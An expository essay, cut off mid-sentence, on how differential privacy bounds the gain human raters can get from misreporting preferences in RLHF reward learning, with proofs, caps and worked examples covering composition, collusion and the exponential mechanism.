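# Differential privacy as a route to approximately truthful feedback in reward learning

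## Raters who may lie, and what differential privacy promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it when they cannot write down a numerical measure of good behaviour. The people who judge are called raters (or labelers, annotators or users), and the standard method treats their answers as honest. But a rater who cares how the finished system behaves may have a reason to lie.

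Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Computer scientists devised it to protect people whose records are in a database. Because it also limits what a person can gain by lying about their data, researchers also use it in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who pursue their own ends.

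### From comparisons to a policy

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. A developer draws prompts from an existing collection and has a pretrained language model write two responses to each. A rater picks one of the two. The developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, which scores any response, by choosing the parameters that make the observed picks most probable. The developer then fine-tunes the language model towards responses that score highly. The result is a policy, a rule that turns prompts into responses. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained this way.

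The raters are often contract workers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, engages people through data-work platforms for tasks including "preference selection", according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' published terms. Developers can also collect comparisons from the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) deals with ordinary anonymous users, for whom contracts, performance tests and trick questions with known answers are not feasible.

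People are not perfectly consistent, so the fitting step needs an assumption about how often someone with given preferences picks each response. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Let r(s, a) be the reward that a person's preferences attach to response a for prompt s. The person then prefers a to b with probability

P(a over b) = exp(r(s, a)) / [exp(r(s, a)) + exp(r(s, b))].

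This equals σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so only the difference between the two rewards matters. The chance of picking a is even when the rewards are equal, about 73 per cent when a's reward is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. A single pick therefore indicates which option is preferred, but how strongly can be learned only from how often each is picked over many comparisons.

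Most of the theory adds that the reward is linear:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a).

Here φ(s, a) is a known list of d numbers that describe the response, and θ is a list of d weights that the developer has to estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating φ as the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and θ as the weights of that last layer. Developers commonly train the whole network, so theorems about θ describe a simplified version of what they do.

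### What a rater stands to gain

Raters disagree, so a single θ cannot represent them all. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each of k raters a separate parameter θᵢ and a fixed set of comparisons to label. These raters care about the final policy, and about the reward model only because it affects that policy.

Rater i's utility from a policy π is the average reward, over prompts, that the rater's true preferences give to π's responses. It is convenient to put this on a scale from 0 to 1. If θᵢ has length at most B and every φ(s, a) has length at most L, every reward lies between −BL and BL, and so does its average Jᵢ(π). The scaled utility is

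uᵢ(π) = (Jᵢ(π) + BL) / (2BL).

Welfare is the average of all the raters' utilities, W(π) = (u₁(π) + … + u_k(π))/k. The scaling shifts and stretches every rater's score by the same amounts, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies by welfare.

An invented example shows how a rater can gain by lying. Three raters each make 100 comparisons between a terse answer and a long one. Two of them prefer the terse answer by a reward margin of 1, and the third prefers the long answer by 1.5. If all three are honest, under the BTL model the first two pick the long answer about 27 times each and the third picks it about 82 times. The long answer wins 136 of 300 comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data ranks it second, and the policy learns to be terse. If the third rater instead answers as though her margin were 5, she picks the long answer about 99 times, its total rises to 153, and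 the reward model ranks it first. She gets the policy she wanted, but the group is worse off because her true margin of 1.5 is smaller than the other two raters' combined margin of 2.

She only exaggerated a preference she already held. Kleine Buening and colleagues have the same sort of behaviour in mind when they describe labelers who systematically misreport to amplify a bias or reinforce a narrative they favour. They also prove that the harm can be severe. In their construction, one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and overstates how much they care about a feature of the responses to which every rater, including the liar, is indifferent. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method for learning from diverse raters, this one false report can bring the policy's average reward close to zero even though a policy with near-maximum reward was available. This worst case,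 built for the proof, shows that the method can be manipulated, but it is not evidence of how often working raters try to do so.

Ordinary RLHF is vulnerable to strategic raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that when raters differ in ways the data does not record, the standard fitting procedure in effect runs a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points according to how many rivals it beats. Voters can game a Borda count by ranking a strong rival lower than they honestly would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that annotators become strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". A contract worker who labels a few hundred pairs and knows nothing about the training code lacks that understanding and would struggle to calculate a useful lie, although exaggerating, as in the case of the three raters, takes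 very little calculation.

### Strategyproof, and nearly so

A training procedure is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is τ-strategyproof if no rater can ever gain more than τ in expected utility by misreporting. In symbols, write π(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ) for the policy that results when rater i supplies the data Dᵢ and everyone else supplies D₋ᵢ. The second condition is

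E[uᵢ(π(truthful Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(π(false Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] − τ

for every rater i, every false report and every D₋ᵢ. Setting τ = 0 gives the first. On the scale above, τ = 0.01 means that the best possible lie is worth a hundredth of the full range of utility. The expectation runs over the randomness in the procedure and in the raters' picks. Using it assumes that raters are risk-neutral, as Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, points out: a rater values a gamble at its average payoff.

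Under the BTL model, an honest rater's picks are random, so a single pick against their usual preference is not a false report. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define misreporting as drawing picks from the wrong θ, which excludes a rater who draws honestly and then alters particular answers. Differential privacy limits the effect of any change to the data, so the privacy argument covers both cases.

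Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that exact strategyproofness requires a large loss of welfare. That loss is the reason for interest in approximate strategyproofness, where τ is above zero.

A rater is honest, in the sense that matters here, if they report their preferences accurately, whether or not those preferences are good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists labelers who are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and the last group can be honest or strategic. A zealot who accurately reports zealous preferences is honest, but becomes strategic by exaggerating them to move the policy.

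Careless raters are a different problem from lying ones, because they save time and effort however the policy turns out. Making the policy less sensitive to their answers therefore does not improve their work. They need a direct incentive to put in effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), for example, designs bonuses and audits that give annotators a reason to check AI output instead of approving it unread.

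Researchers who defend against saboteurs usually make no assumption about what the saboteurs stand to gain. In the work that Kleine Buening and colleagues review, researchers typically let an adversary corrupt some fraction of the comparisons in any way, or flip the stated preferences, and study how well the learner can still do. A strategic rater is a narrower opponent, who stops lying when there is too little to gain from it. Incentive arguments, including the one from privacy, rely on this behavior.

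### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined differential privacy in 2006. It guarantees that the outcome of an analysis will be about the same whether or not a given person contributes data, according to draft guidelines from the US standards institute, NIST (2023), which has since finalised them. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used the method in production.

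The formal definition starts from neighbouring datasets, which are two datasets that differ in one unit of data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset can be D, so the inequality limits decreases in probability as well as increases. Suppose that δ = 0, which researchers call pure privacy, and that some outcome has a 10 per cent chance under D′. Its maximum chance under D is about 11 per cent at ε = 0.1 and about 27 per cent at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the maximum is above 95 per cent, so the guarantee excludes very little.

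The δ term lets a rule exceed the multiplicative limit by a small additive amount. Suppose a rule picks one of the k raters at random and trains only on that rater's data. Changing one rater's data matters only if that rater is picked, so the rule satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/k. Yet the chosen rater's data determines the whole outcome and is completely exposed. Practitioners therefore want δ far below 1/k.

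The guarantee of differential privacy depends on the unit of data it protects. Under item-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one comparison, while under rater-level privacy they differ in everything one rater supplies. A rater planning to lie can falsify all of her comparisons, so rater-level privacy matches the incentive problem directly. Another variant, label privacy, protects only the stated preference and treats the prompt and the two responses as public. Chowdhury and colleagues adopt it, reasoning that developers usually draw prompts from public collections.

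Definitions of changing a unit also vary. In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2018) replace one person's report with another and hold everyone else's fixed, which is the comparison between telling the truth and lying. Many privacy texts instead add or remove a record. Under that definition, swapping a true report for a false one takes a removal and an addition, so a pure guarantee of ε implies one of 2ε under Pai and Roth's definition.

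The oldest mechanism that meets the definition handles a single yes-or-no answer. A rater's true answer is "yes" if they prefer the first of two responses and "no" if they prefer the second. A randomising device keeps that answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before anyone sees it. The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε, so the procedure is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. With ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, the device keeps the true answer with probability 3/4. A recorded "yes" then proves little about the individual, because a rater whose true answer is "no" produces one a quarter of the time.

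The developer can still estimate the group's preference. If a fraction p of raters prefer the first response, the expected share of recorded yeses is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4 = 1/4 + p/2, which the developer can solve for p. With 1,000 raters, 600 of whom prefer the first response, the record should contain about 550 yeses, and doubling 0.55 and subtracting one half recovers 0.6. The typical error from the noise is about three percentage points. Adding raters shrinks that error without changing each rater's protection.

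Flipping answers in this way is an example of the local model of privacy, in which noise is added before the trainer sees the answers. In the central model, the trainer holds the original answers and adds noise during training.

If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, anything computed from its output without further use of the data is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. This property is called post-processing. To see why it holds, suppose a later step f transforms the output of M. The result of f lands in a set S exactly when M's output is one of the values that f sends into S, and the definition of differential privacy already covers that event. If f is random, the same argument applies to each outcome of its randomness. A developer who fits a private reward model can therefore fine-tune a policy against it, and the policy and all the responses it generates are equally private. But a developer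 who returns to the raw comparisons to choose between two candidate policies has used the data again and needs a new guarantee for that choice.

Authors use conflicting letters for these quantities. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for instance, write ε for the gain from lying and n for the number of comparisons per rater. The symbols below distinguish privacy quantities from incentive quantities.

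| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | number of raters |
| m | number of comparisons each rater gives, so that the dataset holds km |
| d | dimension of the reward parameter θ |
| ε | privacy parameter: the largest factor by which one unit of data can multiply a probability is e^ε |
| δ | additive slack in the privacy guarantee |
| τ | the most that any rater can gain in expected utility by misreporting |

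McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) linked privacy to honesty. A rater deciding whether to lie is choosing between two neighbouring datasets, which differ only in whether her comparisons are true or false. If training is differentially private at the rater level, with small ε and δ, it produces each possible policy with nearly the same probability from either dataset. Her expected utility is therefore nearly the same too, so she can gain little by lying.

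## How a privacy guarantee limits the gain from lying

McSherry and Talwar proved a numerical bound on how much a person can gain by lying to a private procedure. They applied their result to auctions, but the proof requires only a private procedure and a person who cares about its outcome. No published paper appears to prove the result for RLHF, so the application to raters here combines general privacy theorems with the definition of a rater's utility given above.

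### The theorem and its proof

Take one rater and hold everyone else's comparisons fixed. Let D be the dataset if she answers honestly and D′ the dataset if she lies. Let M be the whole training procedure, from comparisons to policy, and suppose that it is ε-differentially private at the rater level with δ = 0. Her utility from a policy π is u(π), which lies between 0 and 1. Write v for her expected utility if she is honest and v′ for her expected utility if she lies. Then

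v′ = Σ u(π) · Pr[M(D′) = π]
≤ Σ u(π) · e^ε · Pr[M(D) = π]
= e^ε · v,

where the sums run over all possible policies. The second line applies the definition of privacy to each policy separately. Subtracting v from both sides gives

v′ − v ≤ (e^ε − 1)v ≤ e^ε − 1,

because v is at most 1. An ε-private procedure is therefore τ-strategyproof with τ = e^ε − 1. For ε up to 1, e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε, so she can gain at most 2ε. Pai and Roth give the theorem in this form and credit it to McSherry and Talwar.

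The second line of the proof multiplies an inequality by u(π), which is valid only if u(π) is never negative. Roth warns that if utilities can be negative, a person's expected utility could change from zero to some other value, and no multiplicative factor can bound such a change. A rater's raw average reward Jᵢ ranges from −BL to BL, so the proof needs the version scaled to run from 0 to 1. A gain of τ on that scale is a gain of 2BLτ in raw average reward.

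The cap e^ε − 1 is loose. It exceeds 1 when ε exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), but nobody can gain more than 1 on this scale. Roth gets a tighter cap of ε by applying the inequality in the other direction: v ≥ e^(−ε)v′ ≥ (1 − ε)v′ ≥ v′ − ε. Neither cap accounts for a further constraint. If a lie makes the policies she likes more probable, it must make the other policies less probable by the same total amount, and privacy also limits that decrease.

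### A sharper cap

To use both limits, take any set S of policies. Let p be the probability that training produces a policy in S if she is honest, and q the probability if she lies. Now allow δ to be above zero. The definition of privacy applied to S gives

q ≤ e^ε p + δ.

Applied to the complement of S, with the two datasets swapped, it gives

1 − p ≤ e^ε(1 − q) + δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + (q − p) ≤ e^ε[1 − (q − p)] + 2δ, and solving for the difference gives

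q − p ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

So no lie can raise the probability of any set of policies by more than this. The same limit holds for expected utility. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the expected value is the average of Pr[u(π) > t] as the threshold t runs from 0 to 1. Each of those is the probability of a set of policies, namely the ones she values above t. Lying raises none of them by more than the cap, so it cannot raise their average by more either. The training procedure is therefore τ-strategyproof with

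τ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the same limit as a bound on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Its formula, δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), can be read as describing a device that passes on a rater's answer unchanged with probability δ and otherwise flips it with a probability set by ε. Her answer has full effect in the first case and the limited effect that pure privacy allows in the second. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) uses such a device, called "leaky randomized response", in a proof.

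The table gives both caps for δ = 0.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | Sharper cap, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | above 1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | above 1 | 0.91 |
| 8 | above 1 | 0.999 |

For small ε the sharper cap is close to ε/2, a quarter of the 2ε in the usual statement. At ε = 1 a lie could still raise utility by almost half of its full range. By ε = 3 the theorem rules out very little, and at ε = 8 it rules out almost nothing.

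These figures are for the rater with the most to gain. By the first proof, the gain is at most (e^ε − 1)v, which is small when the rater's honest utility v is low. Applying the same argument to 1 − u shows that the gain is also at most (1 − e^(−ε))(1 − v), which is small when v is close to 1. At ε = 0.5, a rater who expects a utility of 0.1 from honesty can gain at most about 0.065, and one who expects 0.9 can gain at most about 0.04. The full 0.24 is possible only for a rater who expects about 0.38.

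### A case that reaches the cap

A cleverer proof could not give a smaller cap, at least for private procedures in general, as an invented example shows. A single rater compares a detailed answer with a short one. A randomising device records her pick with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other answer otherwise. The developer deploys the recorded answer, but a length limit, fixed in advance, replaces the detailed answer with a refusal. The rater knows this, and she values the detailed answer at 1, the short answer at 0.99 and a refusal at 0.

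If she honestly picks the detailed answer, she probably gets a refusal. At ε = 1 the device keeps her pick with probability 0.731, so her expected utility is 0.269 × 0.99 ≈ 0.266. If she lies and picks the short answer, her expected utility is 0.731 × 0.99 ≈ 0.724. Lying therefore raises her expected utility by about 0.457, just under the cap of 0.462. The gain approaches the cap as the value of the short answer approaches 1.

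The same construction works when δ is above zero. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) derives the limiting case of a device that flips yes-or-no answers. In this case, the device keeps the true answer with probability (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), so the chance of keeping an answer exceeds the chance of flipping it by exactly (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

A given δ does much less harm to honesty than to confidentiality. For example, training on the data of one rater chosen at random from k raters has ε = 0 and δ = 1/k. This exposes the chosen rater completely, but it caps each rater's gain from lying at 1/k, or 0.001 with 1,000 raters, because her answers will almost certainly go unused. A developer who wants only honesty can therefore accept any δ that is small compared with their target τ.

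### From the reward model to the policy

In the proof, M covers the whole process from comparisons to policy, but developers would usually add the noise when they fit the reward model. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the policy has the same privacy guarantee as the fitted θ. The cap therefore holds with the same ε and δ, even if fine-tuning is too complicated to analyse.

The cap covers only what a rater gains through the private reward model. If the raters also wrote example responses, and the developer trained the starting model on those responses without noise, a rater could influence the policy through her examples, and the cap would not limit what she gained that way. It also would not limit gains through the feature map φ if the developer built φ from the raters' data.

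### Any preferences, and no payments

The proof depends only on the range of u, so the developer doesn't need to know what the raters want or assume that their rewards are linear. A rater's utility could even depend on later events, such as how a competitor responds to the policy's release, as long as her comparisons affect those events only through the policy. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, restate McSherry and Talwar's result in these terms, though they object that every other report is nearly optimal too.

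The theorem does not cover rewards paid to a rater that depend directly on her answers, so the incentives they create need a separate analysis. If a developer pays a rater a bonus whenever she agrees with the majority, her answer affects whether she gets the bonus, however private the training is.

The theorem also holds without payments, whereas exact strategyproofness without payments is very restrictive. Nissim and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which any non-trivial strategyproof rule makes one person a dictator when preferences are unrestricted. Payments remove this problem when the aim is to maximise total welfare. The best-known scheme, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, charges each participant for the loss her report causes others. Some researchers have adapted such payments to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider financial incentives often impractical there.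 A private training procedure needs no payments, although it is only approximately strategyproof.

### Particular answers and average answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues count a rater as misreporting only if she draws her picks from a false θ, so their definition compares her average utility when she draws from the true θ with her average utility when she draws from a false one. They rejected a definition based on particular picks because it would make manipulation hard to distinguish from the correction of noise. For example, a rater who prefers terse answers might pick a long one by chance, then change her pick to better reflect her preference.

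The privacy cap holds for particular picks, and from there it extends to averages. Let V(o) be a rater's expected utility when she submits the list of picks o, where the expectation is only over the randomness in training. For any honest list o and any false list o′, the theorem gives

V(o′) − V(o) ≤ τ.

If we draw o from her true parameter and o′ from a false one and average both sides, the right-hand side is still τ and the left-hand side becomes the gain in Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition. The converse does not hold, because a procedure can satisfy the averaged definition even if a rater could gain more than τ by altering some particular lists.

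### Strategyproof without being private

Privacy implies approximate strategyproofness, but a mechanism can be strategyproof without being private, as a median vote shows. Suppose three raters each name the response length they want, and the developer deploys the median. Each rater's utility falls as the deployed length moves away from the one she wants. If the raters ask for 100, 300 and 500 words, the policy writes 300.

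The rater who wants 100 words cannot gain by lying. Any request below 300 leaves the median unchanged, and a request above 300 raises it, which she likes even less. The same holds in reverse for the rater who wants 500, and the one who wants 300 already has her ideal. This reasoning applies whatever lengths they want, so the rule is strategyproof with τ = 0. Nissim and colleagues note that the median is also the best solution to the equivalent problem of placing one facility among people who each want it nearby. Kleine Buening and colleagues also take a median of the parameters they fit for each rater.

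The median vote is not differentially private. If the middle rater asks for 200 words instead of 300, the probability that the policy writes 300 words falls from 1 to 0. With a finite ε, differential privacy allows this drop only if δ is 1, and a guarantee with δ = 1 rules out nothing.

Privacy is a much broader requirement than strategyproofness. Roth proves that a procedure is ε-private if and only if changing one person's data multiplies expected utility by at most e^ε for every non-negative utility function. That includes utility functions that no rater has, such as one that gives 1 to a length of exactly 300 words and 0 to everything else. Strategyproofness requires only that a rater cannot gain from lying, according to her own preferences. The middle rater has a large influence on the outcome, but using it dishonestly would make the outcome worse for her.

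### Counting all of a rater's comparisons

Everything so far has assumed rater-level privacy. Suppose instead that a developer guarantees (ε, δ)-privacy only at the item level, and that a rater supplies m comparisons. To find out how far falsifying all of them could change the outcome, replace her true answers with false ones one at a time. This gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_m in which each differs from the next in one comparison. Applying the definition at every step gives

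Pr[M(D_m) ∈ S] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((m−1)ε)).

Under group privacy, a rater who contributes m comparisons has a total ε of mε, and δ is multiplied by (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With 50 comparisons at an ε of 0.1 each, the total is 5 and the cap on the rater's gain from lying rises from 0.05 to 0.987, which is too high to be a useful limit in practice.

In the same example, δ grows by a factor of about 1,400. Substituting the new values into the formula for the cap shows that, compared with δ = 0, the original δ multiplies the cap by 1 + 2δ/(e^ε − 1), or about 1 + 19δ, regardless of how many comparisons she makes. If δ starts at 0.00001, this effect is negligible, and the incentive guarantee weakens because ε grows.

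The effect of 50 false answers depends on where the noise is added. Suppose training chooses between two policies. The developer counts the answers in favour of one of them, adds a single random number to the count, and deploys that policy if the result passes a threshold. If the random number comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero, the choice is ε-private at the item level. If a rater's 50 answers can move the count from 25 below the threshold to 25 above it, she can raise the policy's chance of deployment from about 4 per cent to about 96 per cent. She could gain as much as 0.92, so the item-level guarantee gives almost no protection here.

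The result is different if a device flips each answer separately. At ε = 0.1, the device keeps an answer with probability about 0.525. Reversing all 50 answers then changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 0.27, whatever the trainer does with the recorded answers. The item-level ε is the same in both cases, but here each answer has its own independent noise. Multiplying ε by m always gives a valid upper bound, but it can greatly overstate what a rater could gain. A developer gets a more accurate figure by analysing the training procedure directly at the rater level.

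Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make the corresponding point about confidentiality. They consider item-level privacy insufficient for RLHF because each person typically contributes many comparisons. The simplest fix is to give each of a rater's m answers a privacy allowance of ε/m, so that the rater's total is ε. To bring the cap for a rater with 50 comparisons back to 0.05, the developer would need an ε of 0.002 per answer. The device would then keep each answer with probability 0.5005, barely different from a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues show that this fix greatly increases the error of the fitted reward model and propose adding noise during training instead.

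### Repeated rounds, duplicate accounts and coalitions

A rater may also influence a system more than once, as when a developer collects new comparisons and retrains in T rounds. If each round is (ε, δ)-private at the rater level, the basic composition rule gives a guarantee of (Tε, Tδ) over all the rounds, even if the results of early rounds determine which prompts and responses the raters see later. Ten rounds at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 1, which caps the gain from lying at 0.46.

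When there are many rounds, a better rule is available. If the developer accepts a small extra δ′, the total ε is at most

ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The leading term grows with the square root of T because independent noise in different rounds partly cancels out. Consider 1,000 training steps with ε = 0.01 each and δ = 0. The basic rule gives a total of 10 and a cap of practically 1. With δ′ = 0.001, the better rule gives a total of about 1.28 and a cap of about 0.56. The 50 separately flipped answers benefit from the same effect, but the count with noise added only once does not, because one random number has to hide all 50 changes.

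Pai and Roth point out that exactly strategyproof rules may lose their incentive guarantees when combined. For example, a majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but a knock-out made of two such votes is not. If a rater's favourite would lose the final but her second choice could win it, she may do better by voting for her second choice in the first round. When differentially private rules are combined, their ε values at worst add up. McSherry and Talwar list this repeatability among the advantages of their approach.

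A person can also control more data than the developer realises by holding duplicate accounts. If privacy protects each account and one person holds *a* accounts, her total ε is *a*ε, as it would be for a group of *a* raters, by the same chain of one-at-a-time changes. A contractor who checks identities can keep *a* close to 1, but a developer who gathers comparisons from anonymous members of the public cannot be sure that *a* is that low, and nothing in the training process would reveal that the cap on her gain from lying had risen.

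If g raters coordinate their lies, the same cap applies to each member's gain, with gε in place of ε. Pai and Roth contrast this with exactly strategyproof rules, which in general offer no protection against collusion. The protection must weaken as the coalition grows, because a training procedure that barely responded to hundreds of raters changing their answers together would be useless for learning what they want.

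The table sets out how the two parameters grow. The examples all start from ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

| What one person or group controls | Total ε | Total δ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| m comparisons, with item-level privacy | mε | δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) | 50 comparisons: ε = 5, cap 0.987 |
| T rounds, with rater-level privacy in each | Tε | Tδ | 10 rounds: ε = 1, cap 0.46 |
| a accounts, with account-level privacy | aε | δ(e^(aε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) | 3 accounts: ε = 0.3, cap 0.15 |
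| g colluding raters, with rater-level privacy | gε | δ(e^(gε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) | 20 raters: ε = 2, cap 0.76 |

These effects multiply. A person with three accounts in each of ten rounds faces a total ε of 3, so the cap is 0.91 instead of the 0.05 that the procedure seemed to guarantee. A rater-level guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing a rater can become ε = 2 for replacing her answers, which raises the cap from 0.46 to 0.76.

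### When raters write the prompts

Zhang and colleagues adopt a rater-level version of label privacy, in which neighbouring datasets differ in all of one rater's stated preferences but contain the same prompts and responses. If the developer assigns the prompts and responses, a rater can falsify only the preferences, so rater-level label privacy is enough for the theorem.

Label privacy is not enough if raters also write the prompts, as people do when they compare responses in their own conversations with a chatbot. Suppose a developer ignores every stated preference and tunes the policy for whichever topic comes up most often in the prompts. This procedure satisfies label privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, so no rater can gain anything by lying about her preferences. But if two topics are tied, one more prompt decides the outcome, so a rater could gain up to the full range of utility by asking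 about something that doesn't interest her.

Less extreme procedures have the same weakness. A rater who chooses her own prompts can concentrate on a feature of responses that nobody else's comparisons involve, such as how the model discusses one small company. The reward model's weight on that feature then depends on her answers alone. Label noise limits what she can achieve by lying in those answers, but not by choosing the prompts strategically. A developer could prevent this by assigning the prompts or by extending rater-level privacy to everything a rater submits.

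Letting raters skip comparisons creates a smaller version of the problem, because a rater who skips selectively changes which pairs the dataset contains. The developer can deal with this by keeping every assigned pair and recording a skip as a third possible answer. The skip is then part of the label, so the privacy guarantee has to cover a change from any of the three answers to any other.

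## Choosing the policy at random, weighted by reported welfare

McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism makes a decision private by choosing among the options at random, giving exponentially higher probability to options with higher scores. Finding the best option and adding noise to it would also protect privacy, but a slightly altered option can be much worse. They point out that a small change in an auction's price can take the seller's revenue from its maximum to zero. This happens, for example, if every buyer will pay at most £10 and the price rises from £10 to £10.01.

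### One draw from a list of policies

Suppose a developer has a list of N candidate policies, such as versions of a language model tuned for different lengths and tones. Each rater i reports a utility ûᵢ(π) between 0 and 1 for every policy π on the list. The score of a policy is its average reported utility,

q(π) = (û₁(π) + … + û_k(π))/k,

which equals its welfare W(π) if the reports are true. The developer then draws one policy, with probability

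Pr[π] = exp(εk q(π)/2) / Σ exp(εk q(π′)/2),

where the sum runs over all the policies on the list. One rater can change a score by at most 1/k, which is the score's sensitivity. The k in the exponent cancels the 1/k, so each rater multiplies the weight of a policy by exp(εûᵢ(π)/2), a number between 1 and e^(ε/2).

With 1,000 raters and ε = 0.1, the weight of a policy is exp(50q). If three policies score 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, the developer draws them with probabilities of 72.7, 26.8 and 0.5 per cent. The developer often draws a policy that is almost as good as the best one, but rarely one that is much worse.

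Raters would not have to state utilities as numbers, because the developer could estimate ûᵢ from rater i's own comparisons and clip the estimate to the range from 0 to 1. If a rater's comparisons affect only her own ûᵢ, the sensitivity is 1/k however many comparisons she makes, so the guarantee covers all her comparisons together without multiplying ε by m. The developer must draw up the list of candidate policies without using the raters' data, because otherwise a rater could gain by influencing which policies are on it.

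### Privacy and the gain from lying

The exponential mechanism is ε-differentially private at the rater level, with δ = 0. If one rater changes her reports, the weight of each policy changes by a factor between e^(−ε/2) and e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. The probability of a policy is its weight divided by the sum, so it rises by a factor of at most e^(ε/2)/e^(−ε/2) = e^ε. Nissim and colleagues give the same proof for scores of any bounded sensitivity.

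The general cap on the gain from lying, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), therefore applies, but a short argument about odds gives a lower cap for this mechanism.

Take any set S of policies. The odds of drawing a policy from S are the total weight of S divided by the total weight of the other policies. By changing her reports, a rater can multiply the first total by at most e^(ε/2) and the second by no less than e^(−ε/2), so she can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. That raises the probability most when the odds start at e^(−ε/2) and end at e^(ε/2). The rise is then

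(e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1),

which is the general cap with ε/2 in place of ε. As in the general proof, a limit that holds for every set of policies also holds for expected utility. At ε = 0.1 no lie can gain more than 0.025, compared with 0.05 under the general cap, and at ε = 1 the limit is 0.24 instead of 0.46.

In the three-policy example, suppose a rater changes her report on the first policy from 1 to 0 and on the second from 0 to 1. This is the largest change she can make between the two, yet it raises the second policy's probability only from 26.8 to 28.8 per cent.

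### The welfare lost to randomness

If the reports are true, then with probability at least 1 − β the welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the best on the list by at most

(2/(kε)) ln(N/β).

Pai and Roth state this bound for a general score and credit it to McSherry and Talwar. For the proof, let W* be the highest welfare on the list. A policy is bad if its welfare is more than t below W*, which means its weight is below exp(εk(W* − t)/2). The weights sum to at least exp(εkW*/2), the weight of the best policy, so the probability of drawing a given bad policy is below exp(−εkt/2). There are fewer than N bad policies, so the probability of drawing any of them is below N exp(−εkt/2). Setting this equal to β and solving for t gives the bound.

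With 1,000 raters, ε = 0.1 and 100 candidate policies, the developer can be 95 per cent sure of losing no more than 0.15 in welfare. Doubling the list to 200 policies adds only 0.014 to this bound, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

The same logarithm makes the mechanism useful in auctions. Pai and Roth consider a seller of software, which costs nothing to copy, who wants to set the single price that earns the most revenue from n buyers. An exactly strategyproof auction from earlier work comes within about √n of the best revenue. Drawing the price with the exponential mechanism, using revenue as the score, comes within about (ln n)/ε. They first restrict the price to a grid, so that the list of possible prices is finite, and choose the spacing to balance the revenue lost to the grid against the revenue lost to randomness.

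A grid works less well for reward models. If a developer allows ten values for each of the d weights in θ, the list has 10^d entries and ln N is about 2.3d. With d = 1,000, and with k and ε as before, the bound on the welfare loss is about 46, which is useless when welfare is on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling from a list that long would also be impractical. The mechanism is better suited to choosing among a few hundred finished policies than to fitting a reward model.

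Unlike the privacy proof, the welfare bound assumes that the reports are true. If g of the k raters misreport, each score is off by at most g/k, and the bound on welfare loss rises by at most 2g/k. Fifty misreporting raters among 1,000 could therefore add up to 0.1 to the welfare loss from randomness. Raters have a small incentive to exaggerate under this mechanism, although suitable payments would remove it.

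### The same formula in ordinary RLHF

Developers who use RLHF rarely train a policy to maximise the estimated reward alone, because it might then exploit errors in the reward model or stop writing fluent text. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference policy π₀, which is usually the language model before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, this is

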